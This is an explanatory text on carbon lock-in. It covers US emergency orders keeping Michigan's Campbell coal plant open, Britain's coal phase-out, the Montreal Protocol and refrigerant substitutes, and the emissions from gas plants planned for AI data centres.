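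Tong and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5C target* that all equipment existing in 2018 would emit about 658 Gt over its remaining life, and that proposed power plants would emit another 188 Gt. The carbon budget, the amount the world could still emit with an even chance of staying within 1.5°C of warming, was then about 580 Gt, so existing equipment alone was enough to exceed it. The world has since emitted roughly 40 Gt a year, which has used up most of that budget.

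These figures assume that owners run everything for its normal life, at its usual rate, and build nothing new. Actual emissions will be higher if companies keep building, and lower if owners close plants early, run them less or fit equipment to capture the carbon dioxide. Tong and colleagues' estimates range from 226 to 1,479 Gt, depending on lifetimes and use. In Scientific American's *Coal Plants Will Emit 300 Billion Tons of Future CO2*, Socolow said that plants rarely fail to reach their life expectancy. Consumers' plan for Campbell was an exception. The plant's committed emissions in 2025 were 93 million tonnes if calculated from its design life, but almost nothing if calculated from its owner's plan.

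### How a plant acquires defenders

The choice between those two dates is partly political. Pierson argued that increasing returns are especially common in politics because people have to act together to achieve much, institutions bind everyone, those in authority can use it to gain more power, and the results of a policy are hard to see.

People find it hard to act together, which favours those with the most at stake. Suppose that closing a plant would save two million customers $30 a year each, or $60 million. It would also cost 300 workers their jobs at $80,000 a year, or $24 million, and the county $10 million in local taxes, leaving a net gain of $26 million. Few customers will attend a public hearing to save $30, but the workers and county officials have strong reasons to go. Each year that the plant runs, more families, schools and local businesses come to depend on it.

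Regulation can also give the owner a reason to keep a plant open. In much of the United States, regulators set a utility's prices so that it recovers its investment and earns a return on whatever customers have not yet repaid. If $500 million is outstanding and the allowed return is 9%, the plant brings in $45 million that year on top of repayments. An owner who fears losing this income will fight closure even if the plant is expensive to run. Regulators can remove this motive by letting the company recover its money after the plant closes, though customers then pay for a plant that produces nothing. Long contracts also discourage closure, because a utility that has promised to pay a mine for a fixed amount of coal each year saves little by burning less.

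Politicians can also protect an industry that helped them gain power. The Trump administration revived the US energy secretary's coal advisory council, which was founded under President Reagan and lapsed under President Biden. According to e-mc2.gr's *Unpacking Trump’s Use of Emergency Powers to Prop Up Coal*, its vice chair is Jimmy Brock, the chief executive of the coal company Core. The council gives coal producers regular access to the secretary that electricity customers lack, though this does not prove that it caused any particular decision.

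Pierson's last reason, that results are hard to see, matters because electricity bills combine the cost of many plants, wires and fuels. A customer whose bill rises by $2 can't easily tell whether an old coal plant or its replacement caused the increase. A firm that makes poor choices in a market tends to lose customers, but voters get a much weaker signal that a choice was poor.

### Britain's exit from coal

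Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012 and about 2% in 2019. The last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on 30 September 2024. Several policies contributed to this decline. European pollution rules led some of the oldest plants to close by 2015. From 2013 the government taxed generators' carbon emissions on top of the European carbon price, and by 2016 the tax was £18 a tonne. In 2015 the government also announced that coal power would end by 2025, and it later brought the date forward by a year.

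The tax worked quickly because Britain already had gas plants with spare capacity. Much of the early fall in coal use came from running these plants more, as in the last row of the carbon price table, and wind power took a growing share later. The gas plants still emitted carbon dioxide, so this first switch cut emissions by much less than a switch to clean power would have.

Coal also had fewer defenders in Britain by then. Most mines had closed in the 1980s and 1990s, which badly hurt mining towns, and the last deep mine shut in 2015. Many remaining plants dated from the 1960s, so their owners had long since recovered most of the original cost and faced large repair bills. The announced end date gave workers and companies years to prepare. Britain's exit is therefore good evidence that a country can stop using coal power, but weaker evidence that a carbon tax alone could displace young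 plants in a country with a large mining industry.

### Emergency orders in the United States

The United States has no national carbon price, but Consumers and its regulators judged that Campbell could be replaced without one. The company decided in 2021 to close the plant early, and later bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant as part of the plan to replace it, alongside other new sources. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that state regulators had found the replacements would be cleaner, cheaper and more than sufficient. The regional grid operator, MISO, also approved the plan. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* reports that MISO found no reliability problem.

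On 23 May 2025, eight days before the closing date, the Department of Energy ordered Campbell to stay available. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the department to require a plant to operate in an emergency, for up to 90 days at a time. The department has renewed the order each time it was due to expire. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) announced the seventh order, which runs until 12 February 2027.

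By early June 2026, IEEFA, an energy research institute, had counted 22 such orders for eight power plants. Most of the plants burn coal, though Eddystone in Pennsylvania burns gas and oil. The Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, told Bloomberg News that "we've got to keep every plant open". The department says that more than 17 gigawatts of coal capacity avoided closure in 2025. POWER counted at least 4.4 gigawatts of coal retirements that the orders had delayed by April 2026. If the department's figure is right, most of the delays had other causes, such as owners' demand forecasts.

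Emergency orders do not always prolong a plant's life. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) also lists brief orders that grid operators requested. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, applied on 11 October 2026 for one that lasted from 13 to 16 October. Grid operators had not requested the orders of May 2025.

### Data centres as a stated reason

Demand from data centres was one of several reasons the Department of Energy gave for keeping Campbell open, but not the original one. The initial concern was a shortage of spare capacity in summer 2025, according to *Order No. 202-25-7* (2025), which renewed the first order that August. The department's public statement on the November order cited winter reliability. By February 2026, in *Order No. 202-26-16*, the department was also describing data centres for artificial intelligence as a new and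 unexpected source of demand, an argument it repeated in May.

The department noted that more than twenty artificial intelligence companies operated in Michigan, but this is poor evidence about data centres because a company can have its office there and its computers somewhere else. The plans of the utility, Consumers Energy, are more relevant. It had announced one gigawatt of supply for a planned data centre and was discussing others as part of a possible nine gigawatts.

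The wider case for a coming shortage is stronger. The body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid rated MISO's region at high risk over the next five years because data centres were adding demand while older plants closed. A 2025 survey by MISO and the states it serves projected a possible surplus in summer 2026, followed by a deficit that would grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2027 to 8.2 gigawatts in 2030, nearly six times Campbell's capacity. New plants could not close the gap quickly, since buyers of gas turbines were waiting one to seven years. A deficit expected in 2030 is a reason to plan, but it does not show that the region faces an emergency within the next 90 days.

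The department's best argument is that closure is hard to reverse. It warned that stopping and restarting an old coal unit could break equipment that takes 30 to 60 days to repair. The plant would also need new staff, contracts and permits, and restarting it would be much harder once the owner had begun to dismantle it. Keeping a plant available therefore has some value as insurance when demand is uncertain. But the same argument would justify keeping almost any old plant for as long as somebody forecast a shortage. Its strength depends on how much the insurance costs and whether anything else could provide it.

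### What the orders cost

The owner estimated that obeying the Campbell orders cost more than $80 million between 23 May and 30 September 2025, or about $615,000 a day, according to Earthjustice's *Trump’s DOE Issues Additional Orders to Illegally Force Indiana Coal Plants*. Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026) reports that the total had passed $300 million by November 2026.

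The best available figure for all the plants together comes from the Sierra Club, which opposes the orders. *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) cites the group's estimate that orders for fossil fuel plants in six states had cost customers more than $600 million. The group attributed over half of this to Campbell, which is consistent with the owner's figure. Consumers, the owner, joined the court case to protect its right to recover the money from customers, so it has less reason to resist the orders than a company that had to absorb the cost.

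Other owners objected. CenterPoint Energy asked the department not to renew its order for a unit at the Culley plant in Indiana, calling an extension "neither practical nor financially responsible", but the department renewed it. Canary Media, an energy news site, reports that two cooperatives that partly own the Craig plant in Colorado also asked the department to reconsider. Craig had broken down in December 2025 with a faulty valve, and running it for another year could cost up to $150 million by some estimates. At the Schahfer plant in Indiana, one of the two units under orders had been unable to generate power since July 2025 because of a damaged turbine. Its owner told state regulators that repairs could take six months or longer, according to Canary Media's *Trump admin’s must-run orders put broken-down coal plants in a bind*.

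The department says that keeping such plants available has prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. Environmental groups reply that there is no evidence Campbell was ever needed to prevent one. MISO declared an emergency during a winter storm in January 2026 because of high demand and breakdowns at other plants, so the danger was real. To prove that Campbell prevented a blackout, however, the department would have to show that the region's remaining reserves at the time were smaller than the plant's output.

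### The court ruling and the seventh order

On 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled unanimously against the first Campbell order (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The three judges held that section 202(c) covers a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. Long-term planning of power plants belongs to the states, which have regulated them for almost a century. The judges reasoned that the department's reading would let it choose its preferred power sources in any state and ignore the safeguards built into state planning.

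The ruling did not close the plant. The disputed order had expired in August 2025, and the department had issued five more by the time the court decided. The department renewed the orders for Culley, Schahfer and Craig later that September, and Campbell's in November. A series of 90-day orders can therefore outlast a lawsuit that takes over a year, unless a court blocks new orders as well as setting aside old ones.

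The department has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A group of states led by West Virginia supports the request, arguing that the ruling limits the department's powers at a difficult time for the grid, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. Michigan, Illinois and Minnesota oppose the department. As of mid-November the court had not said whether it would rehear the case, which could go on to the Supreme Court. The orders for Culley, Schahfer and Craig expire in the second half of December 2026 unless the department renews them again.

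The administration, like Congress and the courts, can prolong coal power. In June 2026 it announced a plan to spend nearly $700 million on coal plants and coal exports, and the Environmental Protection Agency has repealed limits on power plants' greenhouse gas emissions. Repairs made under emergency orders can also keep a plant open after the orders end. Suppose an owner planned to close a plant because an overhaul would raise its running cost from $30 to $50 per MWh. If an order forces the owner to pay for the overhaul, that money is sunk and the running cost is back to $30, so closing the plant is harder to justify than before the emergency began. This is less likely at Campbell, because Consumers has already bought the gas plant that was to replace much of Campbell's output, and that money is sunk too.

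## Refrigerants that damage the ozone layer

Governments have also broken a lock-in on purpose. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), man-made compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, once cooled almost every household refrigerator. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production, and by 1996 richer countries had stopped nearly all of it. But the replacement gases caused other problems, and governments are now trying to phase down one of these gases.

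### How industries came to depend on CFCs

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. In 1928 chemists working for General Motors developed CFCs as a safe replacement. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything, so companies found many other uses for them. By the 1970s CFCs propelled the contents of spray cans, cooled cars and offices, filled the bubbles in insulating foam and cleaned circuit boards.

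A refrigerator's compressor, seals and lubricating oil had to suit its gas, so a manufacturer that changed the gas had to redesign these parts too. Industry later estimated that American equipment worth about $135 billion depended on CFCs. The gas was also a tiny part of a refrigerator's price, so customers had little reason to look for a cheaper gas.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon loses it, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

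### What industry said about substitutes

Spray cans were easy to change. The US Congress passed a ban in 1977, and manufacturers turned to cheap alternatives such as pump sprays. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) describes this switch as costing practically nothing and finds that it prompted hardly any research.

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to freeze the other uses as well. Producers and users of CFCs formed an alliance against the plan, arguing that the science was uncertain and that they had no adequate substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but then largely stopped. In 1986 it said it could probably supply some within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

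The obstacle was therefore commercial as well as technical. Chemists had known of the most promising molecules for decades, but still had to test their toxicity and how they behaved in real machines. No company would pay for that work while customers could buy CFCs for less.

### How the treaty loosened the hold

Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries agreed to freeze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and to halve them by 1998. The limits applied to a country's total, weighted by the damage each gas does to ozone, so governments did not have to decide which uses should end first. Companies that could easily recycle CFCs or use less of them did so, which left more CFCs for companies that could not.

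Cuts with fixed dates also guaranteed a market for substitutes. Suppose a country uses 100,000 tonnes of CFCs a year at $2 a kilogram, and a substitute costs $5. Without a limit, nobody builds a factory to make the substitute. If the law halves the supply of CFCs, and recycling and more careful use save 30,000 tonnes, users still need 20,000 tonnes of the substitute. At $5 a kilogram, that market is worth $100 million a year, and a company can start building a factory before any customer has asked for the product.

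The treaty also limited trade with countries that stayed out. Members could not trade CFCs with them and had to stop importing their CFC-containing products, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country outside the treaty saves $10 million a year by keeping CFCs and earns $100 million a year from exporting refrigerators. If members buy 5% of those exports, it loses $5 million a year and stays out. If they buy 30%, it loses $30 million and has good reason to join. The treaty therefore had increasing returns, because each new member made staying out more expensive for the remaining countries.

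Poorer countries had ten more years to make each cut, but China and India did not consider that enough. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of converting factories in poorer ones. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Two further provisions reduced resistance to the treaty. Governments could request exemptions for uses that were essential to health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible alternative. The best-known exemption was for asthma inhalers. The treaty also limited the production of CFCs but not their use, so people could keep an old refrigerator until it wore out and refill it with recycled gas.

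Finally, the treaty set up panels of scientists, engineers and economists, who report at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and of the substitutes. Members can then tighten the limits on a listed gas by a two-thirds vote, which binds every member without a new round of ratification. Apart from essential uses, the limits on CFCs in richer countries changed as follows:

| Meeting | Limit on CFCs |
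|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 |

### Whether the treaty produced the substitutes

According to a common account, the treaty succeeded because substitutes already existed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for instance, wrote that American manufacturers had already begun switching to safe alternatives. This account fits a pessimistic theory of international agreements, in which countries agree only to do what they would have done anyway at little cost.

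Dugoua tested this account by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 leading substitutes. She compared these counts with those for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Before 1987, few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes, and their number was not rising. Relative to the comparison group, patents then rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. When she instead compared the substitutes with a weighted mix of the other chemicals that matched them more closely, the increases were smaller, at 135% and 180%.

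The number of patents rose gradually after the treaty was signed and was clearly higher only from 1989. It therefore seems unlikely that companies had made the discoveries earlier and kept them secret, because they would have had every reason to file their patents as soon as the treaty was signed, and the number would have jumped. Consumer pressure also seems an unlikely cause, because patents rose about as much for substitutes not used in consumer products.

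Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and established in March 1988 that CFCs had caused it. Companies may therefore have expected strict national laws even without a treaty, and Dugoua's comparison cannot fully separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the treaty. The comparison is still good evidence that most of the work on substitutes came after governments had begun to act together.

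The increase in patents was also modest for the size of the incentive. A 1983 study had estimated that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. Assuming a 500% increase, each 10% rise in price brought only 1.4% to 2.7% more patents. In the patent study by Aghion and colleagues, a 10% rise in fuel prices brought 8.4% to 9.7% more clean-car patents, depending on the method of calculation. The treaty probably worked because the expected price change was so large, not because chemists were unusually quick to respond.

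### Production and ozone since 1987

Within a decade of the treaty, production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, now puts the reduction in all ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%.

The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. The 2022 edition of the four-yearly scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year.

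The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes to an unusually strong ring of winds around the Antarctic. NOAA adds that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their peak.

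Cheating has been a smaller problem than the treaty's own exemptions. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, once widely used to make foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although production should have ended in 2010. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (2019) estimated that ten years of such production would have delayed the end of the ozone hole by only a few years.

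The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators assumed only 0.5% of this material would escape and that its production would decline. Both assumptions were wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Manufacturers use one of these substances, carbon tetrachloride, to make the newest refrigerants.

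### The problems with the replacements

The chemical industry has replaced CFCs with three further families of gas. The table gives one common example of each.

| Family | Example | Ozone damage per kg (CFC-11 = 1) | Warming per kg over 100 years (carbon dioxide = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFCs | HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFCs | HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFOs | HFO-1234yf | 0 | under 5 |

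HCFCs also contain hydrogen, which makes most of them break down before they reach the stratosphere. They were available early and worked in much of the existing equipment. But they still do some damage to ozone, so in 1992 the members agreed to phase them out as well. By then companies were investing in factories and air conditioners that used them. Richer countries largely stopped producing HCFCs for such uses by 2020, and poorer ones have until 2030.

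HFCs contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their consumption was growing by 10–15% a year. UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to the treaty's restrictions on CFCs and HCFCs, along with the rising number of cooling appliances.

Even so, the change helped the climate. A kilogram of HFC-134a causes 87% less warming than a kilogram of CFC-12. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, credit the Montreal Protocol with avoiding more warming than any other treaty. HFCs were a poor choice only compared with gases that cause even less warming.

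HFOs break down within days or weeks, so they cause very little warming. Some, including the HFO-1234yf now used in most new cars in Europe and the United States, turn into trifluoroacetic acid. Rain washes the acid into rivers and groundwater, where it persists and is hard to remove. Concentrations are mostly far below those known to cause harm, but they will keep rising as long as people use these gases. German authorities have proposed classifying the acid as harmful to reproduction. In 2023 five European countries proposed restrictions on persistent fluorinated chemicals that would cover many HFOs.

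Hydrocarbons were another possible replacement for CFCs. They do not harm ozone and barely affect the climate. In 1993 an East German manufacturer, with help from Greenpeace, began to sell refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, and most new household refrigerators in the world now use one of them, isobutane. It is flammable, which limits the amount that is safe in a large air conditioner, but a refrigerator needs very little. The United States did not approve it for household refrigerators until 2011. Chemical companies also had little reason to promote a cheap gas that anybody could sell. The treaty required them to give up CFCs but left the choice of replacement largely to the market.

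### The Kigali Amendment

In October 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and extended it to HFCs, the first gases it covered that do not themselves deplete ozone. Richer countries have to cut production and consumption by 85% by 2036. Most poorer countries, including China, have to cut them by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group that includes India has to cut them by 85% by 2047. The amendment allows some use to continue indefinitely.

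According to a projection in the Secretariat's briefing note, HFC emissions would have grown from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050 without the amendment. The Secretariat expects the cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

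The treaty's own experts estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–2029, allAfrica reported during the negotiations. The members agreed on $695 million, almost half of it left over from earlier years. The Secretariat calls this adequate, but it is little more than half of the experts' lowest figure. A poorer country that cannot afford to convert its factories now will have more HFC equipment to maintain later.

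A 2020 US law follows the Kigali schedule. It holds the supply of HFCs at 60% of the baseline from 2024 to 2028 and lowers it to 30% in 2029. The EPA also restricts which gases new equipment can use, but in 2025 it proposed relaxing some of these rules, including those for supermarkets and cold stores. The proposal did not change the national supply limit, which Congress had set. If companies install more HFC equipment while the supply shrinks, owners will probably pay more to refill it.

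The European Union has gone further. Its 2024 regulation limits the HFCs that companies can put on the market in 2026 to the equivalent of about 43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The limit falls by about half in 2027 and reaches zero in 2050.

Neither set of limits removes the gas already inside machines. R-410A, a common HFC mixture, warms the climate about 2,090 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. If a home air conditioner holds 3 kilograms of R-410A, letting that gas escape has the same effect as releasing about 6.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Multilateral Fund is helping 127 countries list their stocks of unwanted gas and plan how to collect and destroy them.

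### Why carbon dioxide is harder

People often cite the Montreal Protocol as a model for climate policy, but CFCs were easier to give up in several ways.

- A few dozen companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could monitor their factories far more easily than they can monitor every chimney and exhaust pipe.
- The same companies could make the substitutes. DuPont lost one product and gained a more expensive one, whereas a coal mine has nothing to sell to a wind farm.
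- Users hardly noticed the cost. If a refrigerator holds 0.2 kilograms of gas and the price rises from $2 to $15 a kilogram, the refrigerator costs $2.60 more.
- The benefits were enormous by comparison. An American government analysis put the cost to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefits at over $3 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. It would have paid the country to act alone.

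Companies that profit from each new gas have less reason to favour one that nobody can patent, which helps explain why the industry moved to HFCs and then HFOs. The same profit motive can also speed up the next change of refrigerant. American chemical producers that had invested in HFOs supported the 2020 law against HFCs, much as DuPont eventually accepted the end of CFCs.

Dugoua's main objection to treating CFCs as a special case is that the treaty itself helped make them easy to replace. In 1987 negotiators asked only for cuts that industry thought it could achieve with enough research. That research made further cuts cheaper, so three years later governments could agree on a full ban, which had been out of reach in 1987. On this view, a climate agreement can start with small cuts as long as they are binding. The falling prices of batteries and solar panels suggest that carbon dioxide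 emissions can be reduced in a similar way.

The trade limits that made the cuts binding would be much harder to copy for carbon emissions. Under the Montreal Protocol, members threatened to ban even goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. Almost every traded good takes energy to make, and a steel beam made with coal looks the same as one made without it. The European Union's charge on the carbon emitted in making imports, which took full effect in 2026, so far covers only a few products, such as steel, cement and aluminium.

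## Gas power plants for AI data centres

Most of the gas plants that American companies have proposed for data centres have not been built. The companies have spent little on them, so they can cancel a plant far more cheaply than a utility can close one. A data centre is a building full of computers that store and process information, and the largest new ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their developers want more electricity than local grids can quickly supply, so many have turned to on-site generation, in which a power plant at the data centre supplies it directly. Such a plant can run for 30 years or more, several times as long as the data centre's chips are likely to stay in use.

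### Electricity demand from data centres

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Use by AI-focused centres grew by 50%. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. The energy needed for each AI task is falling quickly, but more people are using AI. Tasks such as making a video can also take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple text question.

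The share is higher in the United States. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) puts it at about 4.5% today. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that it will reach 11.8% in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, expects 9–17%. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) projects 10% in its main case and 14% if data centres grow quickly.

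This agreement is fairly reassuring because the methods differ. The Berkeley researchers worked from shipments of computer equipment, while EPRI counted the data centres that developers are building or planning. But both shipments and plans could shrink if investors lost confidence. Rives and Dlin (2026) report for S&P Global that the Berkeley estimates for 2030 differ by as much as 322 TWh, two-thirds of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

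A Harvard study of 403 of the largest American data centres found that they used 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025, more than half of it from fossil fuels (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*). This caused 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, or 0.31 tonnes per megawatt-hour (MWh). An efficient new gas plant emits about 0.37 tonnes per MWh, and many of the plants now on order emit considerably more, so a data centre that runs on its own gas plant will usually cause more emissions than one that takes the average grid mix. This comparison is somewhat unfair to gas, because grid operators often meet extra demand by running existing fossil fuel plants more (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026, *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*).

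### Why developers build their own plants

Data centres use gas plants mainly to save time. In April 2026, the head of the power company NextEra Energy told analysts that large new customers in some parts of the United States wait five to seven years for a grid connection. Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, quote the director of a utility watchdog on the data centre industry's attitude to power: "They're sort of agnostic if it is clean or dirty."

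An invented example shows why speed can matter more than the cost of power. Suppose a data centre draws 1 gigawatt around the clock and earns $5 billion a year after running costs. A combined-cycle gas plant, which uses its waste heat to generate more electricity, costs about $2 billion per gigawatt. If the plant lets the data centre open three years early, the owner earns an extra $15 billion. Even if on-site power costs $30 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, that adds only about $260 million a year. A carbon price of $50 a tonne would add about $160 million more. A charge of that size might close an old coal plant, but it would hardly affect this decision unless a clean source could start just as soon, and faster grid connections would probably have more effect.

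On-site plants also face fewer checks. Before a utility can build a plant and charge its customers for it, it usually has to convince state regulators that the customers need it. Day and Chediak report that developers can build on-site plants without the approval of utilities or grid operators. According to *Data Center Emissions* (Nelder, 2026), utility regulators generally have no authority over on-site plants, so the developer may never have to show that it considered a cleaner plant. On-site plants still need air pollution permits, but *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the environmental watchdog Environmental Integrity Project, alleges that some companies manipulate the permit process to avoid the strictest controls.

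Governments have encouraged the trend. In March 2026 President Trump announced a voluntary "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" for technology companies to build power plants for their data centres or otherwise cover the cost of their electricity. A Texas fund gives grants and loans to new gas plants, including those that sell up to half their capacity to a data centre. Ohio's sales tax exemption for data centres can extend to the gas plants that supply them.

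The IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster way to power large numbers of data centres. A plant without a grid connection needs spare units for breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, so developers have to build 30–70% more capacity than the data centre uses. They also need turbines, and worldwide turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. The backlog now extends to 2032, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *US AI data centers could match Mexico's total CO2 output by 2030*.

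Many developers have therefore switched to piston engines and small turbines derived from aircraft engines, which manufacturers can deliver sooner. Both burn more gas per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant. A temporary shortage of efficient turbines could leave the country with less efficient plants for decades, much as a temporary mechanical problem left typists with QWERTY.

### What companies have planned and what they are building

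In August 2026 the research group Global Energy Monitor reported that 189 GW of the gas power capacity in development in the United States was intended to power data centres directly, almost twice as much as six months earlier (Martos 2026, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). That was half of all the gas capacity in development in the country.

| Stage | For data centres directly | All US gas plants |
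|---|---|---|
| Announced or in pre-construction | 172 GW | 326 GW |
| Under construction | 16.9 GW | 52 GW |
| Total | 189 GW | 378 GW |

The full 378 GW would cost an estimated $647 billion and enlarge the existing gas fleet by about two-thirds. Texas has 77 GW of the plants meant for data centres. One of them, a 7.6 GW project for Amazon, would be the largest power plant of any kind in the United States, according to Heatmap's *How to Understand America's Gigantic Natural Gas Buildout* (2026).

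But only 9% of the gas capacity for data centres was under construction, and the rest may never be built. More than half of the data-centre projects had not named a maker for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter had no planned start year. Developers also postponed about 45 GW of proposed gas plants in the first half of 2026, a figure that appears to be global.

Past experience suggests that most of the proposals will fail. Michael Thomas, founder of the research firm Cleanview, says in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* that about 30% of proposed American gas projects have historically reached operation. He expects 20–25% this time, because many depend on uncertain data centres. At that rate, 38–47 GW of the 189 GW would reach operation. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. The IEA's satellite tracking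 found that developers had begun clearing land or building at about a fifth of the American projects.

There are also signs that growth is slowing. Rives and Dlin report that planned fossil fuel capacity grew by only 1% in the second quarter of 2026, after about two years of double-digit quarterly growth, though analysts warned them against reading much into a single quarter. S&P's total of 157 GW is less than half of Martos's, so the two counts evidently include different projects. Still, even 40 GW of new gas capacity would equal about three-quarters of California's record peak demand.

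### Three estimates of the emissions

Three organisations have estimated the planned plants' annual emissions, and the highest estimate is about twice the lowest. The estimates come from Day and Chediak for Bloomberg, Bird and colleagues for the Environmental Integrity Project, and *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution*, a report by the Sierra Club, which campaigns against fossil fuels. Two of the three use short tons, which are about 9% lighter than metric tonnes.

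| | Bloomberg | Environmental Integrity Project | Sierra Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants included | 126 GW on site | 143 GW on site | On-site plants, plus 40% of 351 GW of plants that serve utilities |
| Assumed use | 60% of full power | The most their permits allow, or full power all year | Permit limits and the Environmental Integrity Project's data for on-site plants |
| Published figure | 318 million metric tonnes | 662 million short tons | About 681 million short tons, in three parts |
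| In metric tonnes | 318 million | 601 million | 618 million |

The first two estimates differ almost entirely because they assume different capacities and running times. Both imply emissions of about 0.48 tonnes per MWh, although Bloomberg assumed simple-cycle turbines, which waste their exhaust heat, while the Environmental Integrity Project combined permit figures with its own estimates for a mixture of technologies. Raising Bloomberg's capacity to 143 GW and its running time to 100% gives 601 Mt, the same as the Environmental Integrity Project's estimate.

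Bloomberg's 60% seems closer to how the plants would operate. If a data centre needs 1 GW and its developer builds 1.3 to 1.7 GW for reliability, the plant runs at an average of 59–77% of full power even if the data centre is always busy. The Environmental Integrity Project's figure is better treated as an upper limit on the plants' own emissions, which Bird and colleagues say can be lower than permits allow. It leaves out emissions from any new pipelines and gas processing plants.

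The Sierra Club's total is close to the Environmental Integrity Project's, but it covers different plants. It consists of 170 million short tons from plants that serve data centres through utilities, nearly 180 million from the twelve on-site projects with the highest emissions, and 331 million from other on-site plants. The first figure is low for 140 GW of gas, apparently because it also takes account of the clean power due to start by 2030. The Sierra Club itself assumed that 40% of the utilities' new gas power will go to data centres, and it calls this assumption conservative.

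The Sierra Club (2026) warns in a press release that the American power sector could emit 2.3 billion tons in 2030, about as much as in 2011. That is roughly the sector's 2025 emissions plus all three amounts. Emissions would reach that level only if developers finished nearly every on-site project within about four years, which is very unlikely given the turbine shortage.

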